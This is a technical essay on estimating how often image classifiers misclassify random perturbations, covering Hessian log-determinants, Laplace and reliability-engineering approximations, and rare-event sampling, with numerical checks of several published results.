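When the loss curves in many directions, the interior and surface formulas require the logarithm of a large determinant. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix, because the product is the rate at which the gradient changes along that vector. Singla, Wallace and colleagues note that this takes about as long as computing a gradient. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for CIFAR-10 images on an NVIDIA 3090 Ti graphics card, computation took about 8 seconds for the full input Hessian and about 0.008 seconds with a single Hessian-vector product.

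The standard way to compute the log-determinant from the full matrix is Cholesky factorization, which writes H as LLᵀ with L triangular. The log-determinant is then twice the sum of the logarithms of L's diagonal entries. According to *Bayesian Inference of Log Determinants* (2017), the time grows as the cube of the number of dimensions and the memory as its square. A laptop can easily handle 3,072 dimensions, which take roughly 10 billion operations and 75 megabytes. But an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and its Hessian would fill about 180 gigabytes.

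The alternative for large matrices uses the fact that log det H is the trace of the matrix logarithm log H. If z is a list of random +1s and −1s, the average of zᵀ log(H) z is exactly this trace. The Lanczos algorithm approximates zᵀ log(H) z with m Hessian-vector products. It starts from z, repeatedly multiplies by H and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This compresses H into an m × m matrix with eigenvalues θ₁, …, θₘ, and

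zᵀ log(H) z ≈ d (w₁ log θ₁ + … + wₘ log θₘ),

where wⱼ is the squared first entry of the j-th eigenvector of the small matrix. *Scalable Log Determinants for Gaussian Process Kernel Learning* (2017) notes that the approximation is exact if H has at most m distinct eigenvalues, but also that the algorithm is numerically unstable. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, adapted tools from numerical linear algebra to estimate the whole spectrum of the Hessian for ImageNet-scale networks.

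The random choice of z adds its own error. If the logarithms of the eigenvalues have standard deviation s, the estimate from one z has a standard error of at most s√(2d). For s = 2.3, meaning that eigenvalues typically vary by a factor of ten, this is up to 180 in 3,072 dimensions. Averaging over 30 random vectors reduces this limit to 33. The volume depends on half the log-determinant, so p could still easily be wrong by a factor of 10 million. With 50 Lanczos steps per vector, the calculation would need 1,500 products, or about 12 seconds at He and colleagues' speed. For photographs of this size, computing the full Hessian is faster and gives the determinant without sampling error, so random vectors are worth using only for larger inputs or for weights.

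### The smallest eigenvalues decide the volume

The estimated volume is proportional to 1/√kᵢ for each eigenvalue kᵢ, so halving an eigenvalue raises p by 41%, whether that eigenvalue is 200 or 0.000001. The small ones matter more in practice because there are thousands of them and they are harder to measure. If the largest eigenvalue is 200, single-precision arithmetic can't reliably distinguish eigenvalues much below 0.00001 from zero. The estimate also depends on the smallest eigenvalues, but for big matrices it is common to compute only the largest. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026), for example, computes the top 5,000 for a network with 410,880 weights, whose full Hessian would take terabytes to store.

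If some eigenvalues are zero or slightly negative, the determinant formula fails. A common fix is damping, which adds a small positive constant to every eigenvalue. Suppose 9 of the 3,072 directions have substantial curvature and the damping constant alone sets the eigenvalues of the other 3,063. Making the constant ten times larger then shrinks the estimated volume by a factor of 10^(3063/2), or about 1,530 orders of magnitude. The Lanczos algorithm handles this matrix very well because the matrix has at most ten distinct eigenvalues, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the constant.

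Leaving out the zero eigenvalues doesn't help either. This replaces the determinant with a pseudo-determinant, the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws* (2025) develops methods for computing both for matrices too large for memory. But in the volume formula, omitting an eigenvalue is the same as setting it to 1, and how much curvature that represents depends on the units. If 3,063 directions were flat, switching from pixel values between 0 and 1 to values between 0 and 255 would change p by about 7,400 orders of magnitude.

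Low rank may also weaken attacks that use the Hessian. Yao and colleagues tried attacks that multiply the gradient by the inverse of the input Hessian. An undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 29.6% and 22.9% accuracy under two such attacks, compared with 15.3% and 12.4% under the corresponding gradient attacks. They suggest that numerical problems from the Hessian's low rank are one of two likely reasons the Hessian-based attacks were weaker.

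### Integrating the flat directions exactly

A direction in which the loss doesn't change needs no curvature at all, because Δ itself limits how far the failing region extends. Suppose that the loss depends on only r directions, and let w be the r coordinates of a perturbation in those directions. If δ is uniform on a ball of radius ε and r is much smaller than d, each coordinate of w is nearly normal with standard deviation ε/√(d + 2), about 0.018ε for d = 3,072. The vulnerable fraction is the probability that w falls inside the r-dimensional ellipsoid

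½ (w − c)ᵀ Hᵣ (w − c) ≤ h,

where c holds the coordinates of δ* and Hᵣ is the curvature matrix for the r directions. With nine curved directions, one can draw millions of values of w and count how many satisfy the inequality without running the network again.

For example, suppose the loss peaks at c = 0.06ε in a single curved direction and the semi-axis is 0.02ε. Every perturbation between 0.04ε and 0.08ε in that direction is then a failure. The normal distribution gives p = 1.3% without a damping constant.

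Using Laplace's method for the curved direction gives a worse answer here. It multiplies the width of the failing region by the size of the ball's cross-section at δ*, which gives 0.35%. But most of the failures are nearer the centre, where the cross-sections are much larger. The low-dimensional calculation avoids this error by including the change in cross-section.

The main assumption is that the flat directions stay flat across the whole set. Tiny curvatures can add up over 3,063 directions. If their average is k̄, the loss at a random point in the ball is about ½k̄ε² lower than the calculation assumes, so this gap must be well below the depth h. A direct check is to move from δ* to random points along the flat directions, staying within Δ, and see whether the loss changes. A ReLU network can fail this test even if its exact Hessian is zero in all those directions, because the next kink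 may be close.

### Smoothing the network

Another remedy is to replace each ReLU with a smooth function. In Singla, Singla and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks had similar accuracy under attack with ReLU (49.3%) and with the smooth function SiLU (48.9%). But retraining produces a different network with a different vulnerable fraction.

One could keep the trained weights and replace max(0, z) with SiLU(bz)/b for a large constant b. This changes each unit's output by at most 0.28/b, although later layers may amplify the difference. A larger b keeps the network closer to the original but makes the bends sharper. For a peak formed by such a bend, the first correction to Laplace's formula grows in proportion to b, so the approximation is accurate only at depths much smaller than the loss change across the rounded part of the bend.

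Another option is to smooth the loss instead of the units. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each input value gives a function with derivatives of every order. For a quadratic peak, this leaves H unchanged and lowers the top by ½σ² times the trace of H. If the failing region is a ball of radius a, the top falls by dσ²h/a². To keep this drop below 1% of h in 3,072 dimensions, σ can be at most a/554, which gives a typical noise vector a length of a/10. The method therefore assumes that the pieces are small compared with a/10, because otherwise the noise rarely crosses enough kinks for the average to reflect the larger shape.

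### When volume follows a different power of depth

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, deals with exact zero eigenvalues in another way. Suppose that the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Near an interior maximum, the share of Δ within h of the worst loss then behaves like

V(h) ≈ C h^λ (log(1/h))^(m−1)

as h shrinks to zero. Here C and λ are positive constants and m is a whole number of at least 1. The logarithm disappears when m = 1. If H is positive definite, λ = d/2 and m = 1, as in the ellipsoid formula. If H is singular, λ can be smaller, and the failing region is then much larger at small depths.

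On the square where u and v run from −1 to 1, the loss ℓ* − u²v² is highest along two crossing lines, and its Hessian is zero where they cross. The share of the square within h of the worst loss is √h (1 + ½ log(1/h)), so λ = ½ and m = 2. At h = 0.0001 this share is 5.6%, compared with 0.008% for the ordinary peak ℓ* − u² − v².

If only 9 of 3,072 directions are curved and the rest are exactly flat, λ is 4.5 instead of 1,536. At small depths, halving h then divides p by 23, whereas under the full-rank formula it would divide p by 10^462.

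The theory describes the limit h → 0, which may be far from the depth of interest. In that limit, λ is d/2 if every eigenvalue is positive, however small. But at a practical depth, the ellipsoid can extend far beyond Δ in many directions, and the volume then grows as if those directions were flat. A ReLU loss is also not analytic at its kinks. If it falls linearly in every direction from a sharp tip, the volume scales as h^d, so the exponent is twice the ordinary d/2.

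Measuring an effective exponent is therefore safer than assuming one. If V(h) = Ch^λ, the mean loss under the tilted distribution is ℓ* − λ/β, so λ is β times the gap between the worst loss and the tilted mean. Langevin sampling can estimate that mean without a Hessian, provided the sampler covers the failing region. The exponent alone doesn't determine p, because C remains unknown. For example, the two disc peaks from earlier both have λ = 1, but their vulnerable fractions are 16% and 0.16%.

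## How can the misclassified fraction be estimated from the nearest failure?

Structural engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A bridge's loads and material strengths are uncertain, and the engineer wants the probability that they combine to make it fail. The usual method expands around the most likely failure instead of the worst one. For a classifier under Gaussian noise, the most likely failure is the smallest perturbation that causes an error, because the noise density falls with distance from the photograph. This method approximates the failure probability directly, so it needs neither the exponentiated-loss integral nor a depth.

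Suppose the noise adds an independent normal value with standard deviation σ to each of the d inputs. Let p be the misclassified fraction under this noise, r the Euclidean length of the nearest failure, and b = r/σ that length in standard deviations.

### A flat decision boundary

If the decision boundary is flat, only the component of the noise perpendicular to it matters. That component is normal with standard deviation σ, so

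p = Φ(−b),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. For b = 3 this is 0.135%, and for b = 5 it is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the boundary is curved, Φ(−b) is an approximation that replaces it with its tangent plane at the nearest failure. Engineers call this the first-order reliability method, and they call the nearest failure the design point or the most probable point.

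The number of dimensions does not appear in Φ(−b), which is a big advantage when the boundary is flat. The earlier example had a flat boundary a tenth of the way from the centre to the edge of a 3,072-dimensional ball, and the formula based on the worst perturbation was wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Treating the uniform noise as normal with the same spread gives b = 5.54 and an estimate of 1 in 68 million, compared with the true value of 1 in 73 million.

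This estimate is also less sensitive to a poor attack than the ellipsoid estimate. If an attack overestimates r by 5% in this example, the estimate of p falls by a factor of 5, whereas a 1% error in the depth changed the ellipsoid estimate by a factor of 5 million.

Mansour and Olsson (2016), in *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment*, describe two ways to search for the design point. One minimises the distance to the failure boundary. The other fixes the distance and looks for the worst performance there, as an ordinary attack on a ball of radius ε does. If the worst margin in the ball is exactly zero, the attack has found the nearest failure. Otherwise, ε needs adjusting. Fixing the distance can take far fewer function evaluations. For a car-crash design problem with 11 random quantities, they quote 3,324 for an optimisation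 that fixed the distance and 26,984 for one that minimised it.

### Adding the curvature of the boundary

To improve on the tangent-plane approximation, we measure all lengths in units of σ. The noise is then a standard normal vector z with density proportional to exp(−½|z|²). Within the failing region, this density is highest at the nearest failure, which lies on the region's boundary. Laplace's method for a maximum at a boundary therefore applies, with −½|z|² in place of βℓ.

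Let s₁, …, s_{d−1} be the coordinates along the tangent plane. Near the design point, the decision boundary lies at a height of

b + ½(κ₁s₁² + … + κ_{d−1}s_{d−1}²)

above the photograph, where the κᵢ are its principal curvatures in units of σ. A positive κᵢ means that the boundary bends away from the photograph. At a height t beyond the boundary, and leaving out smaller terms,

½|z|² ≈ ½b² + bt + ½ Σ (1 + bκᵢ)sᵢ².

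The integral over t contributes 1/b and the integral over each sᵢ contributes √(2π/(1 + bκᵢ)). After division by the normalising constant (2π)^(d/2), the factors that don't involve curvature are exp(−½b²)/(b√(2π)). This is the standard approximation to Φ(−b) for large b, and it is 9% too high at b = 3. Using Φ(−b) itself makes the formula exact for a plane:

p ≈ Φ(−b) × (1 + bκ₁)^(−1/2) × … × (1 + bκ_{d−1})^(−1/2).

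Breitung published this second-order estimate in 1984. Mansour and Olsson write it with minus signs in the brackets because they use the opposite sign convention for curvature.

The formula requires bκᵢ > −1 for every i. If bκᵢ = −1, the boundary curves around the photograph as tightly as a sphere of radius r, so to second order the nearby boundary points in that direction are all equally close, and the formula gives infinity. If bκᵢ < −1, moving along the boundary in that direction leads to a closer failure, so the search hasn't found the nearest one.

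The curvatures come from the margin's derivatives at the nearest failure. Let G be the length of its gradient, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of its tangential Hessian. If a sideways step raises the margin, the boundary (where the margin is zero) must be closer to the photograph there. Balancing the two effects gives

κᵢ = −σλᵢ/G, and therefore bκᵢ = −rλᵢ/G.

Since σ cancels from bκᵢ, the product only needs to be calculated once for all noise levels. For a fixed network with a single nearest failure and a smooth boundary around it, the estimate becomes exact as σ shrinks.

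This calculation avoids two difficulties of the ellipsoid formula. Replacing the margin with cross-entropy in a two-class problem changes the ellipsoid's volume but not the decision boundary, so b and every κᵢ stay the same. Near-zero eigenvalues also cause much less trouble, because a direction without curvature contributes a factor of 1 here, whereas it made the ellipsoid infinitely long.

Engineers often struggle to obtain the second derivatives that Breitung's estimate needs. Mathew, Prajith and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling based Neural Network framework for Reliability and Sensitivity Prediction*, train a small neural network to imitate a model of a vibrating composite plate, then differentiate the network. An image classifier is already a network and can be differentiated directly, but if it uses ReLU units, its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Breitung's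 estimate then reduces to Φ(−b) unless the curvatures are estimated by comparing gradients at points a finite distance apart.

In two dimensions, with b = 3 and κ = 0.5, the tangent plane gives a misclassified fraction of 0.135% and Breitung's formula gives 0.085%. Numerical integration over the parabolic boundary gives 0.082%, so here the curvature correction removes nearly all of the tangent-plane error.

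### A thousand small curvatures

The correction can fail badly when there are many directions, even if the curvature in each is tiny. Take b = 3 again, but with 1,000 sideways directions that all have the same curvature κ, and assume that the boundary is exactly parabolic. The sideways noise then matters only through W = s₁² + … + s₁₀₀₀², which has a chi-squared distribution with 1,000 degrees of freedom. The true p is the average of Φ(−3 − ½κW), a one-dimensional integral that is easy to compute:

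| κ | Tangent plane | Breitung's formula | Numerical integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.00135 | 5,550 | 0.97 |
| −0.002 | 0.00135 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| 0.002 | 0.00135 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 0.00135 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

For κ = 0.01, the estimate from Breitung's formula is about 190,000 times too high. For κ = −0.01, the formula gives an impossible probability of 5,550, even though bκ is −0.03 and easily meets the condition.

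The reason is that Gaussian noise in many dimensions almost never lands near the design point. W is close to 1,000, so a typical draw lies about 32σ to the side, more than ten times as far as the nearest failure. At that distance, the boundary has moved by about 500κ. For κ = 0.01, the boundary is therefore 8σ away from a typical draw instead of 3σ.

Breitung's formula replaces Φ(−b − q) with Φ(−b) exp(−bq), where q = ½κW is the distance the boundary has moved. This omits a factor of roughly exp(−½q²), which is 0.6 for q = 1 but 0.000004 for q = 5. In the sideways coordinates, ½q² is a radial fourth-order term, the same kind of term that made the Laplace formula for Z(β) fail in high dimensions.

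Since W varies little, a simple remedy is to move the boundary by its average displacement:

p ≈ Φ(−(b + ½ Σ κᵢ)).

This is within 2% of the integral for κ = ±0.002. For κ = 0.01 it is too low by a factor of 4.4, still far better than Breitung's formula. It also needs only the sum of the curvatures, not a determinant. That sum is −σ/G times the trace of the margin's tangential Hessian, which the random vectors of +1s and −1s from the previous section can estimate with one Hessian-vector product each.

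When all the curvatures are available, a saddle-point approximation is more accurate. It expands around the sideways displacement at which failures typically occur, and gives

p ≈ Φ(−w), where w² = 2tb − t² + Σ log(1 + κᵢt).

Here t is the solution of t = b + ½ Σ κᵢ/(1 + κᵢt), and w has the same sign as t. If the boundary is flat, t and w both equal b. For the four curvatures in the table, this formula agrees with numerical integration to within 1%.

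Engineers know about these problems. Mansour and Olsson warn that Breitung's formula is less accurate for small to moderate b. They also report that the most common second-order methods can work poorly when there are many random variables or when the curvatures are small, negative or very uneven. A classifier with thousands of inputs could meet all of these conditions at once.

A very slight bend in the boundary could explain why Sutton and colleagues' network misclassified 4.15% of large random perturbations of one cat photograph. A flat boundary at the attack's distance of 1.94, a tenth of the ball's radius, would give a misclassified fraction of about 1 in 68 million. If the boundary bends towards the photograph with a radius of curvature of about 140 in every sideways direction, the shifted-boundary formula gives 4.15%. That radius is more than 70 times the distance to the failure, so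 the boundary would look flat in any picture of the area around the failure. For the same curvatures, Breitung's formula would give about 26, which is impossible for a probability.

### When the boundary is not a parabola

Even exact integration over a parabola can still give a misleading estimate, because the real boundary may be parabolic only near the design point. Engineers handle non-Gaussian noise by transforming each variable into a standard normal one and finding the nearest failure in the new coordinates. This transformation bends a flat boundary. An example with uniform noise has a known answer to compare the estimate with.

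Suppose that each of 3,072 inputs moves independently and uniformly between −ε and ε, and that a flat boundary faces a corner of this cube at distance √3 ε from the centre. This is three standard deviations of the noise in that direction. A sum of so many independent values is almost exactly normal, so p is 0.135%. After the transformation, the nearest failure is at b = 2.17, and the boundary has 3,071 equal curvatures with bκ = 0.0015. The estimates are:

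| Method | Estimate of p |
|---|---|
| Tangent plane | 1.5% |
| Breitung's formula | 0.142% |
| Exact integration over the parabola | 0.057% |
| True value | 0.135% |

Breitung's formula happens to do best here because its error nearly cancels the parabola's. The true boundary moves away from the centre more slowly than the parabola does, and second derivatives at the design point cannot capture this difference. A good result from Breitung's formula in thousands of dimensions is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be good.

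### Half-space predictions on image classifiers

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested the flat-boundary model in the opposite direction. It measured the error rate p under noise and used it to predict the distance to the nearest error, r = −σΦ⁻¹(p). For a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, this distance is 0.23, less than a twentieth of the length of a typical noise vector with 3,072 values.

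The paper illustrates the prediction with two photographs. For one from CIFAR-10, with noise of σ = 0.04, the model predicted an error at distance 0.081 and a targeted attack found one at 0.159. For the other, an ImageNet photograph of a panda with noise of σ = 0.08, the model predicted an error at 0.246 and the attack found one at 0.189.

One of the CIFAR-10 figures is probably wrong. The paper reports that 0.21% of the noise draws changed the label to "frog", but that rate would give a distance of 0.115. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the decimal point may be in the wrong place.

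These predictions are within a factor of two, which is accurate enough to show that nearby adversarial examples needn't be surprising. Estimates of p from the attack distance are much less accurate. For the CIFAR-10 photograph, the distance of 0.159 gives Φ(−b) of about 1 in 28,000, which is 60 times lower than an error rate of 0.21% and 600 times lower than one of 2.1%. For the panda, the distance of 0.189 gives 0.9%, nine times the 0.1% of draws that the network labelled as a miniature poodle.

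The CIFAR-10 attack may have missed a closer error. A missed error can't explain the panda result, because a closer miniature-poodle error would raise the estimate further above the measured value. The boundary must, on balance, curve away from the photograph relative to its tangent plane. In about 150,000 dimensions, an average κ of 0.00001 would be enough to explain the difference.

An attack allowed to target any wrong class found a much closer error for the panda, at distance 0.024, where the network classified the image as "indri" (a kind of lemur). If the boundary there were flat, 38% of the noise would fall beyond it. Estimating the fraction for all errors therefore requires searching every wrong class. A very close failure doesn't by itself mean that p is large.

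The paper also measured distances from noisy photographs instead of clean ones. Let R be the median distance from a noisy photograph to the nearest error. For any failing region with p below one half, whatever its shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that

p ≤ Φ(−R/σ),

with equality for a flat boundary. This looks like the first-order estimate, but noisy photographs are already far enough out to feel the effect of the curvature. For the parabolic boundary with κ = 0.01, R is about 7.65σ and the bound is 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴, less than four times the true p. With κ = 0.002 it is within 2%.

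For each test photograph, the researchers made 1,000 noisy copies and ran a 200-step attack on each. For the five networks they examined, the measured relationship between R and p was close to the bound. This supports using R to estimate p, but an attack can overestimate R, in which case the calculated bound may not hold. The procedure takes 200,000 attack steps per photograph, but R shouldn't vary much between noisy copies in high dimensions, so far fewer copies would probably be enough.

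### Networks with many near-failure points

An estimate based on a single design point can miss other failures that are almost as close. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one flat boundary at 4σ and another at 4.04σ on the opposite side. Counting only the nearer one leaves out about 46% of p.

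*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a way to find all the important points of a ReLU network. It uses mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Unlike a gradient attack, the solver finds the nearest failure exactly. The procedure then draws a plane through that point, perpendicular to the line joining it to the photograph, discards everything beyond the plane and finds the nearest failure in what remains. It repeats this until no failures are left.

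At the end, every failure lies beyond at least one of the planes. If their distances are b₁, b₂, … in units of σ, then

p ≤ Φ(−b₁) + Φ(−b₂) + …

This upper bound is guaranteed only if the search runs to completion. Bai and colleagues found 217 points around one input to a telescope-image classifier with 10 input units and two hidden layers of 20 units. For that input, p is therefore at most 217 times Φ(−b₁).

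Bai and colleagues also prove that the ratio of log p to −½b₁² approaches 1 as the failure threshold rises and failures become rarer. The nearest failure therefore determines the leading exponential rate at which p shrinks. However, the limit gives little information about p at a practical noise level, because the limit would be the same if p were 217 times larger.

The 2021 experiment used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The network had two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and classified about 95% of images correctly. The search took a week to find the first 100 points for one image, and the researchers stopped it there without knowing how many remained. Some of these points may belong to the same failing region, since one region can bend around the image and need several planes to cover it.

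To find out how much the later points mattered, Bai and colleagues estimated p from 10 billion ordinary noise draws and compared it with the failures beyond each plane. Adding up their figures gives the share of p that the nearest points account for:

| σ | p | Nearest point | Nearest two | Nearest ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 78% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.19 | 4.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 79% | 91% | 93% |
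| 0.18 | 1.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 79% | 91% | 94% |
| 0.17 | 3.15 × 10⁻⁷ | 81% | 94% | 96% |

The shares at σ = 0.17 are the least certain, because p has an error of about 5% there. The researchers estimated p by drawing noise around some of the points and reweighting it, a method that can also pick up failures beyond other planes. Their estimates barely changed as they varied the number of points from 1 to 41.

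These results also allow a rough check of the first-order estimate, Φ(−b₁). For σ = 0.2, 47.3% of draws centred on the nearest failure were errors beyond its plane, compared with 50% if everything beyond the plane were an error. The boundary therefore bends back a little, by an average of about 0.07σ if the draws beyond the plane that aren't errors lie next to it. In that case, Φ(−b₁) would be about a third larger than the probability of the failures beyond the plane, which make up 78% of p. If everything close to the plane fails instead, the two probabilities are almost equal. Φ(−b₁) should therefore be between 20% below p and 10% above it.

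The dependence of p on σ fits as well. A flat boundary at distance 0.846 would reproduce all four values of p to within about 3%, even though p varies by a factor of 37.

The network's small size probably explains much of this success. Its first layer has only 20 units, so its output depends on at most 20 combinations of the 784 pixels. The boundary is exactly flat in the other 764 directions, so thousands of tiny curvatures can't add up as they did on the parabola. A convolutional network for colour photographs usually has no such bottleneck. The exact search is also unlikely to be practical for such a network, since it needs a week for 100 points with only 40 ReLU units.

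## How do the estimates compare with sampling and other measurements?

The Laplace and nearest-failure estimates predict the vulnerable fraction from derivatives at one or a few points, so checking them requires a measurement that doesn't depend on those points. For a small network, plain random sampling can measure fractions down to about one in a hundred million. Smaller fractions need a more efficient method.

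### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks, with the margin as the score. The procedure draws N random perturbations from μ and finds the margin that the top tenth of them reach. It keeps that tenth, discards the rest, and copies the ones it kept until there are N again. Each copy then takes a series of small random steps. If μ is uniform, the procedure rejects any step that leaves Δ or takes the margin below the current level, so the copies spread out over the part of Δ where the margin is above that level. The procedure repeats the selection and copying until the level reaches zero, where the network errs. Each completed stage multiplies the estimate by a tenth, and the last one multiplies it by the share of perturbations that make the network err.

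Estimating a fraction of 10⁻⁷ takes seven stages. If the N copies become fully independent at each stage, the relative error after K stages is about √(9K/N), or 8% for K = 7 and N = 10,000. With 1,000 steps per copy, this requires 60 million runs of the network, compared with 1.6 billion for plain sampling at the same accuracy.

Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 safety properties had a counterexample and 328 had none. Splitting classified all 500 correctly in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes and 10 billion draws per property, and still missed the counterexamples for eight of the properties where they were rarest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and let every pixel value vary within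 a fixed range. Splitting took a few minutes per estimate and agreed closely with 5 billion plain draws, which took about twenty minutes. For a DenseNet with 2 million parameters on CIFAR-100, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and also agreed with a sampling estimate that used 5 million draws and took an hour.

These reference values only cover fractions large enough for plain sampling to measure. For rarer failures, the evidence for the estimates is that they stabilised as the number of steps per copy increased. CIFAR-10 needed more steps than MNIST, which has about a quarter as many inputs.

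Splitting can measure much smaller fractions than plain sampling can. When Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST network through robust training, they treated a fraction as zero only below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The training targeted changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and also reduced the vulnerable fraction for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 the fraction began to rise again after about 20 epochs. Splitting could in principle check even a Laplace estimate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A thousand stages with N = 10,000 would take about 10 billion runs and, if the copies were independent, would be accurate to within a factor of two or three.

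The method can still miss a region. Suppose that at some level, nearly all the remaining perturbations lead up to a broad peak that stops just short of an error, and only 1 in 100,000 leads up to a second peak that reaches an error. Then there is a 90% chance that none of 10,000 copies leads to the second peak, and small steps are unlikely to cross to it from the first.

### Linearizing the classifier

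*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) estimates the fraction of Gaussian perturbations that a network misclassifies, without an attack or a search for rare failures. Let gᵢ be the predicted class's score minus class i's, and let Gᵢ be the length of the gradient of gᵢ, both calculated at the clean photograph. If the scores were linear, the boundary with class i would be bᵢ = gᵢ/(σGᵢ) standard deviations from the photograph, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With two classes, the estimate is Φ(−b). This is the tangent-plane formula from the previous section, but with b calculated at the photograph instead of at the nearest failure.

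With more classes, adding the values of Φ(−bᵢ) would count some perturbations more than once, because a perturbation can cross several boundaries. Han and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the noise crosses none of them. This is a multivariate normal probability, with correlations equal to the cosines of the angles between the gradients. For ten classes it has nine dimensions, however many pixels the photograph has.

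They call this the Taylor estimator. Their other estimator, MMSE (minimum mean squared error), first averages the scores and gradients over several noisy copies of the photograph. Averaging accounts for some curvature because, if gᵢ is quadratic, its average over the noise differs from its value at the photograph by ½σ² times the trace of its Hessian. To leading order, this difference moves the boundary by the same amount as the shifted-boundary formula in the previous section. In the example with b = 3 and 1,000 directions of curvature 0.002, the Taylor estimator gives 0.00135, while MMSE with many copies gives the correct value, 0.000032.

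Han and colleagues tested the estimators on four image datasets with linear models, convolutional networks and transformers, using 10,000 noisy copies per image as the reference. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MMSE was the most accurate, closely followed by Taylor. Both became less accurate as the noise increased. The network's softmax confidence was a poor substitute, partly because it doesn't depend on the noise level σ.

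For 50 CIFAR-10 images on a GPU, sampling took 19 minutes and 56 seconds, Taylor took 2 seconds and MMSE took 6 seconds. The paper's text gives speed-ups of 35 times for Taylor and 17 times for MMSE, but dividing the run times gives about 600 and 200. The timing test used only five noisy copies for MMSE, while the accuracy test used 500.

Five noisy copies are probably too few to estimate p when failures are rare. On the scale of b, the score gap of one copy has a standard deviation of about 1, so the average of five has a standard deviation of about 0.45. At b = 4, an error of that size changes the estimate of p by a factor of six or seven. Using each noise vector together with its negative would cancel most of this variation. The 10,000-draw reference is too small to test either estimator on rare failures, because it would usually contain no failures if the true fraction were 10⁻⁵.

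### Learning which perturbations are close to failure

Subset simulation is the engineering name for a method almost identical to multilevel splitting. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses it with a learned score in place of the margin. A network turns each perturbed image into a short list of numbers and is trained to place failures and non-failures in different areas. A formula then scores how close a new image is to the known failures, and subset simulation uses this score to set its levels.

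The reference values for MNIST came from a million random perturbations of each image. The best five of 13 scoring formulas were chosen using 50 images and tested on another 100. The reference vulnerable fraction averaged 0.403%. SCARCE's averages were between 0.402% and 0.403%, with a mean absolute error of about 0.001 percentage points. A conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.964%, with an error 400 to 500 times as large.

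This is weaker evidence than it seems. A failure rate of 0.4% is common enough that about 25,000 plain draws would measure it to within 10%. SCARCE used 660,000 to 715,000 runs per image, only about 30% fewer than the reference. The conventional method it beat was also unusually inaccurate, since Webb and colleagues' version of splitting agreed with plain sampling on MNIST.

The reported error is also suspiciously small. If every image had a vulnerable fraction of 0.4%, the million-draw reference would have an average error of 0.005 percentage points from chance alone, about four times SCARCE's reported error. An error as small as SCARCE's is plausible if about five of the 100 images account for nearly all the failures. Otherwise, SCARCE and the reference may have shared some of their data.

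SCARCE's estimate is theoretically guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be at most 20 times the true probability, provided that no stage overestimates on average. This limits overestimates but not underestimates, which are more dangerous when someone uses the estimate to argue that a network is safe.

The learned score may also need to change with the application. Wang and colleagues applied SCARCE to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. One of the five best formulas on MNIST had an average error of 57% on jailbreaks, while another formula had an error of 2.6%. However, the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

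### Volume near a decision boundary

*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) measures how much of a region lies within a chosen small distance of the decision boundary. The method applies a one-step gradient attack to random points drawn around training images and counts a point as close to the boundary if a step of at most that distance changes the label. A one-step attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the result is in principle a lower bound.

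The share of points near the boundary can be very different from the vulnerable fraction. It includes points on both sides of the boundary but excludes those deep inside a failing region. For a thin layer, it is proportional to the boundary's surface area. Suppose the failures in a disc of radius 1 fill a smaller disc of radius 0.4. The vulnerable fraction is 16%, and the points within 0.01 of the boundary make up 1.6% of the disc. If the failures instead fill 100 separate discs of radius 0.04, the vulnerable fraction is still 16%, but the share near the boundary is also 16%.

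Burfitt and colleagues used 100,000 random points per measurement and distances of 0.0003 to 0.003 per pixel value. To study generalization, they compared networks trained with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. For convolutional networks, the boundary volume around the training images was usually lowest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The pattern was less consistent for fully connected networks.

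The measurement doesn't validate an estimate of p, but the same procedure could help find failures the estimate missed. If short attacks from random points in Δ often reach errors far outside the Laplace ellipsoid, the estimate should include at least one more failing region.

### Correcting a Laplace estimate with samples

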